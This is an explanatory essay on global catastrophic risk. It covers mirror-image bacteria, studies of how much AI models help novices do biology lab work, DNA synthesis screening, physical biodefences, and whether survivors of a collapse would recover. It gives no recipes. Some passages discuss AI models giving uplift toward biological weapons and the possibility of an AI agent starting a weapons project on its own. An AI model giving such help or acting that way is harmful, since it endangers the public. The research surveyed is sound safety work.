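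These are expert guesses about work that nobody has done. *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025) gives the strongest reasons to expect a long wait. Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University in China, which makes mirror molecules, needed almost four years to make one large piece of a mirror protein. A bacterium has hundreds to thousands of different components, many of which biologists have not yet described. When Zhu wrote, nobody knew how to assemble even an ordinary living cell from parts.

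In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genes, grow and divide for a few generations. It contains ordinary molecules, not mirror ones, and according to the Straits Times article it isn't alive in the usual sense. Still, it weakens the argument that assembling a cell is too far off to plan for.

### Changed plans and new rules

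Some of the people who raised the alarm had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria became a leading candidate, Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). The foundation awarded two grants towards mirror cells that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Also in 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to investigate biological dangers, including mirror bacteria.

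Katarzyna Adamala and Michael Kay held one of the foundation's grants. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse, 2024) recounts how they later turned against the goal. Their objections deserve more attention than those of critics with nothing to lose, because scientists who give up their own project are less likely to be simply hostile to the research, though they could still be wrong about the ecology.

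In 2025, scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris, Manchester and the United States. In a March 2026 brief quoted by United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those from mirror molecules low. The board wanted a global forum to agree limits before anyone could make a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a worldwide moratorium. In July, the US government, which had paid for some of the early work, barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

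No treaty forbids making mirror bacteria, and a private company could fall outside most of these rules. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting in late September 2026 to work on recommendations.

### The dispute over limits

Few scientists defend making mirror bacteria. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Nature that "pretty much everybody agrees" it would be bad, as Smithsonian magazine reported. Most of the argument is about which research that could lead to them should be restricted.

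Zhu thinks the call for limits is premature. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and provoke milder immune responses, so chemists are developing dozens of them as drugs. Mirror enzymes might also break down plastic waste. He argues that if governments stopped basic research because of something this distant, they would have to do the same in many other fields. He also thinks the immune system might notice a mirror bacterium more easily than it notices isolated mirror molecules, because the handedness of some complex sugars on cells is less uniform.

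Those who want limits reply that useful mirror molecules can be made without a living mirror organism. WHO thinks that chemical methods could probably supply enough of them for medicine, and says that mirror molecules are not its concern. This answers much, but not all, of Zhu's case. Some scientists also want to forbid mirror ribosomes, the machines that would make mirror proteins, because they regard them as a major step towards mirror life. Zhu has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 and believes it would greatly speed up drug discovery. He declares competing interests, but the benefits he describes are possible, and a ban would reduce the chance of achieving them.

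Zhu proposes that governments wait to regulate until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He expects there would still be time then, since a mirror cell would be much harder to make. Waiting would spare a lot of harmless research, but it would also require governments to act quickly, and SpudCell appeared within a year of his proposal. Drafting the rules now and deciding in advance what would trigger them would burden researchers very little, even if Zhu is right that mirror cells are a long way off.

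### Seeing the danger and building the organism

Louis Pasteur imagined a mirror-image living world in 1860, and scientists discussed the risks of mirror bacteria informally for decades before anyone assessed them thoroughly. The basic argument takes a few minutes to explain, but turning it into a serious warning took experts in several fields, who had to work out whether the bacteria would starve, what would kill them and how immune systems would respond. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, says that all 43 people who wrote the article and technical report began as sceptics.

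Shortly before the report came out, Esvelt tested whether an AI could help other biologists reach the same conclusion. He gave 12 people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if somebody released a mirror bacterium. Ten could use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as the web, and two had only the web. An AI marked their answers out of 100 against the report. Those with Claude averaged 28.5 and the other two 43.5, while a magazine article from 2010 scored 36. Claude's answers often misled people with the claim that the bacteria would have nothing to eat. When Esvelt questioned the same model himself, trying not to give hints, its summary scored 80. A smaller model scored 5 even with his help.

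The groups were tiny, and the marks measure agreement with the report, which may itself be wrong. Esvelt also knew which lines of thought were worth pursuing. His result suggests that the model could follow the argument, but that people who didn't already suspect the danger couldn't get it to. The model dates from 2024, and AI has improved greatly since. But nobody can simply repeat the test with a newer model, because the answer is now public and probably in its training data.

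People can identify a possible catastrophe from general principles, although in this case they also drew on decades of other people's experiments. They can't confirm the danger from general principles, and the only complete test would be to make a mirror bacterium.

To make mirror bacteria, someone who had read the technical report would still need the laboratory, half a billion dollars and years of specialised work that the estimates assume. Mirror bacteria are therefore not a recipe for ruin in Nielsen's sense, at least for now. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed, but he was describing a system more capable than any that existed then, and such a system would still need people or machines to do the chemistry.

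## Whether attack is getting easier faster than defence

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, educated members and a wish to bring about the apocalypse, but its biological weapons failed. Its leaders are among the clearest historical examples of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Whether a similar group would fail today depends partly on what stopped Aum.

### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

The cult began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, according to Nielsen. Many were in their twenties and thirties, and some had expertise in science and technology. At first the leaders only predicted an apocalypse, in which a nuclear war between the United States and Japan in 1997 would kill most of humanity and spare their followers. After they failed to gain political power in 1990, they decided to cause the apocalypse themselves. They worked on chemical weapons, biological weapons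 and missiles, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium.

The cult's nerve gas killed people, but historians know of no deaths from its biological attacks. Nielsen nevertheless describes the chemical and biological programmes together as "especially successful". Even the nerve gas did far less than the cult hoped. The cult's attacks killed dozens, although the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, writes that police found enough of the gas to kill over four million people. His figure presumably assumes that every dose reaches somebody, and the cult could not spread the gas that effectively.

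Aum's scientists might have lacked skill, patience, good advice or luck, and a single failed programme can't show which mattered most. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks developing such weapons is probably far easier now than it was then. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much easier the work has become for non-experts.

### Skill that instructions don't carry

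One common explanation for failures like Aum's is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that written instructions don't carry. Laboratory work is in some ways like playing the violin, which a person can't learn just by reading about it. A written procedure also comes from a particular laboratory. Someone who follows it elsewhere will have different water, equipment and ingredients, and may have to adjust the procedure without knowing which difference matters.

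If the main barrier is tacit knowledge, an AI that gives perfect written instructions removes only a lesser obstacle. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack in the organisation's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026).

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people rely on this barrier too much. They point out that "tacit knowledge" covers several different things. Some is judgement that experts could write down but seldom do, some is manual skill, and some belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together. They estimate that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, and can learn to recognise common mistakes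 in weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience.

They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, so many people already have the basic skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, likewise warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

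This is a good argument against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection. The Norwegian's case is weaker evidence about biology, since he made an explosive, and nobody counts the people who tried something similar and gave up. The distinction between basic skill and expert judgement also matters more for extinction than for smaller attacks. Attempts to build a weapon that does what no natural disease has done would presumably fail in ways nobody had documented, and the makers would need judgement that takes years to acquire.

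### A trial with 153 beginners

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Most studies of uplift in biology have asked people to answer questions or write plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested beginners in a laboratory.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the tasks, and the judges did not know which group each result came from.

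Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the result gives no reason to think that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. The AI group also tended to get further before stopping, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

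The researchers then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less trust than one planned beforehand, but it used more of the evidence than a count of nine successful people could.

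The trial was much less sensitive than Hong's team had intended. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do, but it does little to show that they made no difference.

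The trial was easier than a real project because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous process. It was also harder in some ways, since they had only four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study at home. A determined group would have longer, and might be better at using AI than people with four hours of training in it. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe.

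### Bad hands or bad advice

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, offered a different explanation for the low success rate in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. In the original count, 56 people had asked for the right materials and only 12 had then succeeded, which suggested that clumsy laboratory work was the main problem.

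According to the notebooks, many of the 56 asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent for all 56. The AI models often gave bad advice, but the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

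This weakens the claim that the trial demonstrated a barrier of tacit knowledge. But 41 per cent is the most optimistic reading, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez's team also did not repeat the laboratory work with beginners using newer models. Better advice should produce more uplift, but measuring how much will require repeating the trial.

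If modest uplift from AI made 42,000 people able to devastate civilisation instead of 30,000, which is 1.4 times as many, the earlier calculation about a few willing people would put the risk over a century at about 34 per cent, up from about 26. That would be a serious increase, but much smaller than the jump to near-certainty if a million people had that ability. Hong's figure of 1.4 is also for ordinary laboratory tasks, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a much harder project.

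### What the developers report

AI developers publish system cards that describe a model's abilities and safeguards. In their 2026 system cards, they treat some models as having reached the threshold for giving serious help with known biological or chemical weapons, but not the higher threshold for novel ones. In June, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons.

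These judgements concern different people and newer models than the trial, so they need not conflict with it. Hong's team studied beginners using AI models from 2025. A well-resourced group could employ experts, who would notice when an AI was wrong and ask better questions, so an AI might help such a group a good deal while doing little for a beginner. A company can also, out of caution, treat a model as having reached a threshold, so the decision to apply stronger safeguards does not in itself show how much uplift the model gives.

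The threshold for novel weapons matters more for extinction. A known weapon could cause a catastrophe, but no known disease has come close to killing every human. If an AI helped experts make known weapons faster, that would not show that it could design one able to overcome distance, isolation and natural resistance.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, November 2026) describes tests by OpenAI that come closer to this question. In one, the model had to predict whether experiments would support particular hypotheses, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. This is much like the test suggested earlier for reasoning without a laboratory, although 21 results are very few. In another, the model had to invent new methods of prediction in computational biology. In a third, an outside company had it carry out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms.

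Simulations leave out the laboratory work that most of Hong's participants failed at. Machines might do that work too. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments on DNA. The person making the request needs less skill because other people have already built much of it into the laboratory. But people still prepared the ingredients, replaced supplies, dealt with some breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals, and Turner notes that they don't show that a beginner could do dangerous work.

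So far, the worry is about people who use AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, but argues that the possibility still deserves attention.

### Why defence may lag

An attacker can choose when to act. A group might spend five years on a weapon, while doctors would have to start on a treatment after people began to fall ill. AI could help both sides work faster, but it would not remove this difference in timing, because a vaccine would still need testing, manufacturing and delivery however quickly an AI designed it. The attacker may face delays just as long, but can get through them before anyone else knows about the weapon.

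Defenders also have to protect a great many people. Even a vaccine that reached 95 per cent of humanity would leave 410 million people without it, though many of them would benefit from the immunity of those around them.

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the Munich Security Conference held in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from government, science and industry responded to a fictional pandemic that an extremist group had started with the help of AI. The scenario began with about 55,000 known cases. Thirteen months later, when people began to receive an effective vaccine, there had been 857 million cases and 60 million deaths.

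From the participants' discussion, the organisers concluded that the scenario was plausible, and that AI was both lowering the barriers to biological weapons and increasing the harm they might do. They also found several points at which governments and companies could intervene, and warned against unduly limiting useful science. They recommended national AI safety institutes, research on safeguards, an international platform for sharing good practice, and using AI to prepare for pandemics.

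An exercise can show what well-informed people find believable and how they might respond, but not how likely the attack is, because its designers chose the death toll and made the attackers competent. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that discussion of unconventional weapons has become "fantastical" and that nightmare scenarios have come to dominate policy. They have a point, since a vivid story can easily be mistaken for an estimate. But the NTI scenario is modest compared with those in arguments about extinction. Its 60 million deaths are about 0.7 per cent of humanity, and its fictional attackers expected to survive.

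### Protection that works against anything

Some defences work without anyone knowing what the disease is. A good mask filters out particles whatever they carry, and a closed door keeps out infected visitors. These measures can be ready before an attack, which removes much of the attacker's advantage in timing.

Masks are especially effective if they clean the air that people breathe out as well as the air they breathe in. Suppose each mask stops 80 per cent of the particles passing through it, and infections are proportional to the particles that get through. When two people wear masks, a fifth of a fifth, or 4 per cent, of the particles pass from one to the other. If everyone wore one all the time, each case of a disease with an R0 of 5 would infect 0.2 people on average, and the epidemic would quickly shrink. Nobody wears a mask all the time, so the real reduction would be smaller, but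 the calculation applies to any airborne disease that spreads from person to person.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), examined whether such defences could protect the United States in three very bad scenarios. Each scenario assumed a nearly worst-case disease and a nearly best-case response, in which the government acted quickly and the public cooperated widely.

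The first scenario is a deadly disease that spreads rapidly through the air. The researchers recommend stockpiling enough reusable masks for all essential workers, and equipment to clean the air in their workplaces. They set a target of 2.5 "equivalent air changes" an hour, which means supplying two and a half times the room's volume in clean air every hour. If the air mixes well, that removes about 92 per cent of the airborne particles within an hour, though an infected person would keep adding more. Most people could presumably stay at home while the protected workers maintained supplies of food, water and electricity.

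In the second scenario, the disease infects much of the population before anyone has visible symptoms. To detect it, Patel's team propose testing sewage from ten large international airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. Laboratories would read whatever genetic material the samples contained, so they would not have to know in advance what to look for. If cases doubled every three days, noticing an outbreak at 1,000 cases instead of a million would give people an extra 30 days to respond.

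The third scenario most resembles what people fear from mirror bacteria, because the organism multiplies and persists in the environment. Closing borders and waiting would not be enough. The researchers consider full-body suits and shelters that pump in filtered air, so that any leak blows outwards. They recommend building prototypes and answering basic questions about how well these would work, so these defences are much further from ready than the masks.

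The study concludes that physical defences are plausible in all three scenarios, and that a single government could afford the investments. This is encouraging, particularly because the study assumes such dangerous diseases. But it estimates what the United States would need, not what the country has stockpiled, and a real government might act more slowly than the study assumes. The study shows that defence could keep up if people paid for it in advance.

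The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters. Nielsen's example is a missile shield, which would have a very different effect if countries built it before they had large numbers of long-range missiles rather than after. He also worries about what he calls dominant recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what people had built beforehand. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. An airborne disease is not dominant, because people already know how to keep particles out of the air they breathe.

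### Rules for made-to-order DNA

One way to try to prevent an attack is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which biologists routinely buy from the companies that make it. Screening means checking both what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. In the United States, private organisations began this work after an experiment in 2002 showed that people might misuse the technology (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). By the mid-2000s, companies could choose to use screening software.

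The rules have become much stronger since then. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 framework with a new national policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded life-science researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with government-tested software, verify their customers, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in the laboratory. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

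Bills in both houses of Congress would make screening mandatory. One, from the senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would apply to every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Unusually, the industries concerned want screening to be required. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, signed an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

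Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread the practice without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them. This approach is promising, and considerably faster than negotiating with each country.

### Several defences at once

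In August, RAND (2026) set out nine safeguards that could work together. Three would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one would expand the screening of materials and customers. Two would detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The other three would deter attacks through early warning, a rapid response to outbreaks and better ways of identifying who was responsible.

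If each of nine measures independently stopped 30 per cent of attackers, only about 4 per cent would get past all of them. Real measures aren't independent, and RAND expects them to work differently on different people. Losing access to materials and information might stop someone working alone. A rich organisation or a government is harder to stop, but it has more to lose if others find out what it is doing.

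The threat of punishment would do little to deter people who expected the world to end, like the leaders of Aum, but the prospect of failure might still discourage them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases its recommendations for the United States on this idea. A country that can detect a disease early and keep functioning gives an attacker less reason to try. The same preparations would help in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if no one attacked.

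Some governments have begun to spend that money. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The government has promised £100 million of public money, along with up to £200 million in computing, model access and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab is part of a £165 million national programme. RAND cautions that some of the defences it recommends will take years to build and test, and that several depend on other countries taking part.

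Nobody has measured whether attack is getting easier faster than defence is improving. The uplift trial covered one summer, so it can't show a trend, and there is no comparable figure for how much harder it has become to start a pandemic. AI systems have clearly improved at biology faster than governments have stockpiled masks. It is reasonable to think this has raised the risk of a catastrophe, at least until the slower preparations are in place.

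Defenders have to protect nearly everyone to prevent mass death, but far fewer people need to survive to prevent extinction. An attacker trying to cause extinction therefore has to reach almost everyone. Masks, clean air and isolation that saved only one person in a thousand would be a terrible failure for governments, but could be enough to keep the species going. This makes a patchy defence much more useful against extinction than its performance in an ordinary pandemic would suggest. It would be less useful against an organism that stayed in the soil and air, because the survivors would have to keep making filters and remain protected for as long as the organism lasted.

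## Whether survivors of a collapse would recover

Most people now rely on strangers to run the farms, power stations and ships that keep them fed. A disaster that initially spared hundreds of millions of people might therefore kill many of them later, when those systems stopped working. If civilisation is fragile enough, a catastrophe could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching everyone directly.

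### How efficiency can make a society fragile

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse even if nobody draws a black ball from Bostrom's urn, because people build useful inventions on top of one another until too much depends on each. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society will eventually become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

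Farming is his main example. A family farm in the age of horses needed the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and a farmer who lost a horse could often borrow one. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips, specialist workers and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a dairy farmer might not know how much feed is in stock. Going back to the old methods is hard because people have scrapped the equipment and the workers who understood it have retired.

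Suppose a system needs all of its n parts, and the parts fail independently with probabilities F1, F2 and so on. The chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F1)(1 − F2)...(1 − Fn)

A system that needs all of its 50 parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, has about a 40 per cent chance of failing that year. Giving every part an independent spare would reduce this to about 0.5 per cent. But spares cost money and usually sit idle, so companies that compete on price have a reason to get rid of them.

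Some backups also share a single point of failure. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut. Manheim adds that a company's losses are limited to its own value, however much its failure harms others, so it will spend less on resilience than society needs. Moderate spending might even make things worse, because if failures become rare but not impossible, people will build much more on a weak system before it fails.

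Manheim accepts that the hypothesis rests on several assumptions. Efficiency must continue to take priority over resilience in at least one critical system, economic growth must not create so much surplus that resilience becomes easy to afford, and weaknesses must remain hard to find. Any of these assumptions could be false. He acknowledges that computer networks are fairly robust because engineers designed them to be. Like Bostrom's hypothesis, his doesn't include a date by which the predicted outcome should occur. It predicts collapse, which could leave hundreds of millions of farmers alive.

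### From absent workers to empty shelves

A deadly pandemic could stop much of the economy without damaging any machines. *Securing civilization against catastrophic pandemics* warns that societies will collapse if too many essential workers die or refuse to work. This is nearly true by definition unless "too many" is given a number. In *How resilient is the United States’ food system to pandemics?*, Huff, Beyeler and colleagues (2015) tried to find that number with a computer model. They concluded that losing more than a quarter of the workforce could cause widespread food shortages.

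The trouble might begin when control-room staff, repair crews and fuel drivers stay at home because they are ill, caring for relatives or afraid. Power cuts then last longer. Waterworks have to run their pumps on generators, which need diesel that fewer drivers are delivering. Food factories, already short of staff, lose electricity and clean water. Once people go hungry, more of them leave work to look for food, which makes the earlier shortages worse.

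Parts of this chain have happened. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, rice yields in Liberia fell by 12 per cent nationally and by up to 25 per cent in the worst-affected districts, largely because people feared infection. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025), in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, cite this as a warning, since few Liberians caught Ebola compared with the number of people infected in a flu pandemic. Labour shortages during COVID-19 cut US livestock processing by up to 45 per cent, according to *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* (2025).

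Yet the United States avoided major food shortages, as Institute for Progress' *How to maintain food supplies in future pandemics* notes. ASU News' *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held* (2026) reports that lorries and trains kept running while crops rotted in the fields, because the shortage of workers was worst in harvesting and processing. This is good evidence that people can adapt, but weaker evidence that they would do so in a pandemic so deadly that going to work might mean a one in three chance of dying.

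The best way to stop the chain is to make it safe to go to work, so that it never starts. Mulhall's team estimates that the United States might have to protect as many as 45 million vital workers, but the largest supply of suitable masks it identified was about 4.8 million reusable ones owned by private companies. The team therefore recommends plans to share out these masks, change shift patterns and house key staff on site. It also recommends back-up plans for meeting basic needs if the infrastructure fails anyway. For example, a town with hand pumps and a local store of grain could still have water and food for a time after losing its electricity.

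Deaths and absences from work affect the food supply differently. In the comments on an analysis of collapse by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, one reader argued that if a pandemic killed half of humanity, the survivors would need only half as much food, could keep the better half of the farms, oil wells and power stations running, and might have more per person than before. Another replied that industry would collapse because people would not turn up for work. The first seems right about the period after the pandemic, and the second about the pandemic itself. The danger of running out of food is greatest during the epidemic, because people who stay at home still need to eat.

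### The Black Death and the Americas after 1492

The Black Death killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europeans within about five years of its arrival in 1347, but governments, churches and markets carried on. England lost perhaps half its people, and so many labourers died that the rest could demand higher pay. In 1351 Parliament passed a law to hold wages down, and the government enforced it. The plague kept coming back, and much of Europe did not regain its earlier population until the sixteenth century.

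The Americas suffered much worse. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the indigenous population fell by about 90 per cent in roughly a century after 1492, from some 60 million to 6 million. Diseases from Europe caused most of the deaths, but war, forced labour and hunger added to them. The Aztec and Inca empires fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies within a few decades of contact. The Taíno of Hispaniola had numbered at least 100,000, but by 1548 a Spanish chronicler doubted that even 500 were left. Many societies ended, but most of the peoples survived, and millions of people still speak Quechua, Nahuatl and the Mayan languages.

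These cases show that a population can lose half or even nine-tenths of its people without dying out, including when the survivors face a hostile invader. They are a less reliable guide to how a modern city would fare, because most medieval Europeans worked on the land and could go on feeding themselves when trade faltered. The reader who expected plenty after a pandemic also claimed that neither disaster reduced the survivors' food per head. The rise in English wages supports this for Europe, but it is harder to believe of the Americas, where conquest disrupted farming.

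### How many people a species needs

A minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to persist for many generations. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 for humans, provided there are enough of both sexes. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), a summary of an interview with her, mentions 300. Estimates for animals are often higher. Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed 30 years of these estimates in 2007 and found a median of about 4,200.

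The estimates differ partly because some consider only inbreeding. A population loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety in each generation, where N is the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population. The loss is 1 per cent per generation at N = 50 and 0.1 per cent at N = 500. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin suggested that 50 would be enough to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve a species' ability to adapt in the long term.

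Real populations have to be larger than these figures suggest, because some individuals have many offspring and others have none. An idealised population of 500 might correspond to several thousand real people. Other estimates also allow for bad luck, such as droughts and storms, and depend on how much safety the researcher wants. A population needs to be far bigger to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations than to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century.

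Falling below the minimum makes extinction more likely but does not guarantee it. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, about ten million people whose ancestors went through a bottleneck of some 350 individuals 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. The 350 is an idealised figure of the kind Franklin used, so the real community was probably larger, and it could trade with the people around it. The example still suggests that a bottleneck does limited harm if the population grows quickly afterwards. Growing at 1 per cent a year, 300 people would become 10,000 in about 350 years. For such a small group, a failed harvest in the first decade is probably a bigger danger than inbreeding.

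### What the survivors would live on

Rodriguez considers three catastrophes, which kill 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of humanity. The second and third also damage infrastructure and cool the climate for up to ten years. She judges it "exceedingly unlikely" that the first would lead fairly directly to extinction within about a generation, "very unlikely" that the second would and "fairly unlikely" that the third would. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

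Much of Rodriguez's optimism comes from the food and supplies that the dead would leave behind. If billions of people survived, they would use these up within months or a year, and she expects many would die fighting over them. A smaller number could live on them for much longer. The optimistic reader estimated that the world's cattle, sheep, pigs and goats could provide hundreds of billions of person-days of food. Two hundred billion would feed 8.2 billion people for 24 days, or 82 million people for nearly seven years if they could preserve the meat. Rodriguez calls the time these supplies would last the grace period, during which survivors could learn to farm, fish and hunt.

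Many survivors would not need to learn to farm, since Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. The rest might struggle. Several parties of European explorers starved in places where the local people lived well. They were fit and well supplied but did not know how to find or prepare the food around them. Rodriguez looked up the techniques they lacked in a popular survival handbook and found nearly all of them. Such a handbook would help, but written instructions have the same weakness in farming as in laboratory work, and someone who misreads them may have to wait a year for another harvest.

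Farming might fail if smoke or dust blocked the sunlight. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce suggested producing food without normal crops by growing mushrooms on dead trees, extracting sugar from plant fibre, and feeding natural gas to bacteria that people or animals could eat. Several of these methods need working factories, so survivors of a collapse would have to rely on simpler ones, such as fishing, gathering seaweed and growing hardy crops near the equator.

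Denkenberger directs the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research group that employs some of Mulhall's team. According to Rodriguez, Denkenberger does not expect the population to fall below the minimum viable size even in fairly extreme cases of blocked sunlight.

Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent only an hour or two on some of the questions, including whether survivors would find one another and whether they would fight, so her probabilities are informed guesses. History gives good reason to accept her conclusion about a 50 per cent loss, but there is no comparable evidence for a loss of 99.99 per cent.

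### Islands as refuges

Islands can keep a disease out, and some could also support their inhabitants without outside help. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, compared island countries as possible refuges from extreme pandemics and from disasters that block sunlight. Australia and New Zealand ranked near the top for both. New Zealand has more than five million people, over a thousand times the median minimum viable population that Traill's team found for other species.

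Border controls on islands worked relatively well during COVID-19, as New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre points out. But a refuge also has to keep functioning if shipping stops. New Zealand grows far more food than its people eat, but its farms depend on diesel, and it imports all its refined fuel. Without a substitute or a large reserve, the country could escape the disease and then struggle to harvest its crops. Boyd and Wilson recommend preparing to meet basic needs in any global disaster, rather than making a separate plan for each hazard. This seems right, because a fuel reserve would help whether a war, a volcano or a pandemic stopped the ships.

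### When every group faces the same danger

Rodriguez assumes in her calculations that each group's fate is independent of the others'. If 800,000 survivors lived in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of all 80 dying out would be about 1 in 4,600. If there were also a 5 per cent chance of something that would kill every group, the risk of extinction would rise to just over 5 per cent, and having ten times as many groups would barely reduce it. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculations understate the risk if the groups' fates are linked.

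A permanent hazard would be one such link. The cooling in her scenarios ends within a decade, after which farming gets easier, but there would be no such relief from an organism that stayed in the soil and attacked both people and crops. A group with a 2 per cent chance of dying out each year would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. The species could still continue if surviving groups founded new settlements faster than old ones died out, as people have often done. To cause extinction, a permanent hazard would therefore have to stop communities from growing as well as destroy some of them.

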